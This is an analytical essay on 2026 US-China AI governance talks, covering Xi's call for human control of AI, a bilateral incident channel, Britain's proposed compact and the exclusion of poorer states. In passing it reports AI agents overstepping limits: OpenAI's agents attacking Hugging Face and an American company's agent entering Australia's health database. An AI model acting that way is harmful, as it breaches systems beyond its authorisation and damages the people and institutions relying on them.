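Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) contains one sentence on AI, in which Xi said that the two countries should coordinate to guard against safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". In the same account, Xinhua wrote that "the two sides agreed" to draw up an action plan for their relationship. Chinese officials usually choose such phrases carefully, so they were probably presenting human control as Xi's proposal rather than a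 joint commitment.

Trump said that he and Xi had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, as Catherine Thorbecke noted in *The AI arms race has a new front*. He also said in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global regulation that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The two remarks are compatible if the guardrails apply only to the United States and China, or if they are voluntary.

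Bessent described the agreement more specifically the next day, in an interview reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, and later that no major military operation should be launched without a human involved.

These are very different rules. If a general approved an attack by 500 drones and software then chose every target, the general's approval would satisfy the second rule, but the software's choices would break the first. Either rule would go further than the 2024 agreement between Biden and Xi, which covered only nuclear weapons.

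Xi's phrase is broader still, because it also applies to civilian AI, but it doesn't specify who must be in control or what they must be able to do. Neither government has published a text containing the military agreement or explained how it would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). The agreement would also be very hard to verify. Satellites could see the launchers limited by the arms control treaties of 1972, but they can't show whether an officer or a program gave an order.

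### Talks, statements and constraints

None of these meetings has yet produced an agreement that requires a government or a company to give anything up. The incident channel comes closest, because governments would be asked to share embarrassing information. The General Assembly created a working institution when it appointed the panel, but governments can ignore what the panel writes.

Most of the measures that constrained conduct were unilateral. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. Treasury Secretary Bessent, who did the most to arrange the talks, said afterwards that competition would not affect the agreement on military AI. In the same interview, he called the technological lead of American laboratories the best defence against "dangerous"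 Chinese models.

Britain wants a broader agreement. On 30 November Andy Burnham, the prime minister, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, according to a statement from his office. He plans to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Human oversight resembles Xi's phrase, and disclosure overlaps with the channel that Trump accepted, so the headings should not alarm either government.

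However, the United States has asked the G20 not to govern AI, so Burnham will have to show that a compact would not amount to governing it. The easiest way would be to make the compact voluntary, as the New Delhi declaration was. Independent checks would be more valuable but much harder to obtain. Trump and Xi are expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, which may show how much room Britain has to pursue a compact.

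### Why the talks began

The United States rejected global governance in February but agreed to talks in May, after Anthropic had announced Mythos in between. ChinaFile's editors think the model "spooked officials" into opening the dialogue, and Bessent's concern about who might get hold of such models supports this. Mythos was evidence of a capability rather than an accident, so it probably changed what some American officials believed about the danger. It also changed how they saw the country's interests, because they now badly wanted to keep such a model away from criminals.

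The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents came too late to explain the May agreement. It may help explain why the September agreement included a channel for incidents, but two armed rivals could have agreed to one anyway because they feared an uncontrolled crisis between them.

Trade is the main rival explanation for the AI dialogue. The US and Chinese presidents met three times in seven months, and AI was one item in a package with tariffs, farm exports and a trade truce that runs until 10 January 2027. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that officials discussed AI during their economic and trade consultations in September. The Chinese list of that month's outcomes also includes two giant pandas for the Atlanta zoo. Governments that want a summit to look successful need things to announce, and a dialogue commits them to little.

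Former American officials gave Chow (2026) a less friendly reason for safety talks in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, saying the talks would offer Washington insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. If both governments hold talks for this reason, they may keep talking for years without reducing any danger.

All of these probably contributed, and nobody outside the two governments can tell how much each one mattered. But the talks did not require the leaders to agree about the danger. Trump dismissed calls for new guardrails in the same month that he agreed to the incident channel.

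### How the four positions did

Dong's position describes 2026 well. Governments formed no unified framework, set up rival groups and even argued about what to call the technology. There is much less evidence for her more hopeful claim that governments learn from competing. Nothing in the record of these meetings shows the United States or China adopting a rule because it had worked for the other.

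Events in 2026 count against the strong version of Pouget and colleagues' claim, at least for talks. The United States voted against the UN panel and declined to back the International AI Safety Report, and then agreed to a dialogue before the panel had published anything. A defender could fairly reply that Pouget and colleagues did not mean talks when they wrote of coordination, and a common assessment could supply the missing definition of an incident. Some participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise also thought the two scientific reports had helped different forums converge on similar risks, but that convergence did not produce common rules in 2026.

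Those who blame rival interests would have predicted most of the refusals. Both governments accepted terms that demanded little of them, and the United States tightened its chip controls while talking about safety. But this view's defenders can explain the talks as self-interest, and they would have explained a failure to talk in the same way. A commitment that both governments kept despite major sacrifices would be better evidence against the view, but neither made one.

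Two governments accepted the same incident channel even though they use different names for the technology and give different accounts of its dangers. This looks like a success for those who want agreement on measures without agreement on reasons. But the governments agreed on the word "incident" and left the particulars open, while Sunstein's judges do the reverse, agreeing on particulars and leaving the abstractions open. Until officials list the reportable events, the channel is closer to a promise to "ensure responsible AI development" than to the 72-hour rule that the three imaginary states could sign.

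### States without a seat

The most specific arrangement of the year, agreed in September, was between two countries. Australia could not have used it when an American company's AI agent entered its health database, and neither government has promised to pass warnings on to others. In July, Komaitis warned that if the UN avoided contentious issues, they would move to places where fewer people have a voice, such as closed boardrooms and negotiations among a few states. The September agreement fits that warning, although the two governments had agreed to talk before the Geneva meeting.

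A defender of the bilateral talks could say that they reduce a danger to everyone. If the channel prevents a misunderstood cyberattack from starting a war, Kenya and Peru benefit even though they took no part in the talks. Roberts and colleagues' point that only a few places can develop advanced AI also supports starting with a small group of states.

The defence works for accidents and crises between the two powers. It is much weaker for other harms, because a channel between Washington and Beijing does nothing for a country whose main problem is that it can't afford computing power or test the models it imports. Komaitis writes that many representatives of developing countries raised such concerns in Geneva, and that others listened politely but kept the concerns separate from the main discussion.

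Taking part in the UN's discussions also costs money, so Finlay and Bogantes Zamora want a trust fund, similar to the one that supports the IPCC, to pay for poorer governments, researchers and civil society groups to join them. They also want small groups of countries to test regulations together and share the results, which would be closer to Dong's idea of learning than anything the larger powers did in 2026.

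Several participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise saw Geneva more favourably, and more than one called it the first genuine opportunity for governments of the Global South to shape AI governance. Those governments may not have many more, because the General Assembly has so far provided for only one further session of the dialogue, in New York in May 2027, although the scientific panel has a three-year mandate.
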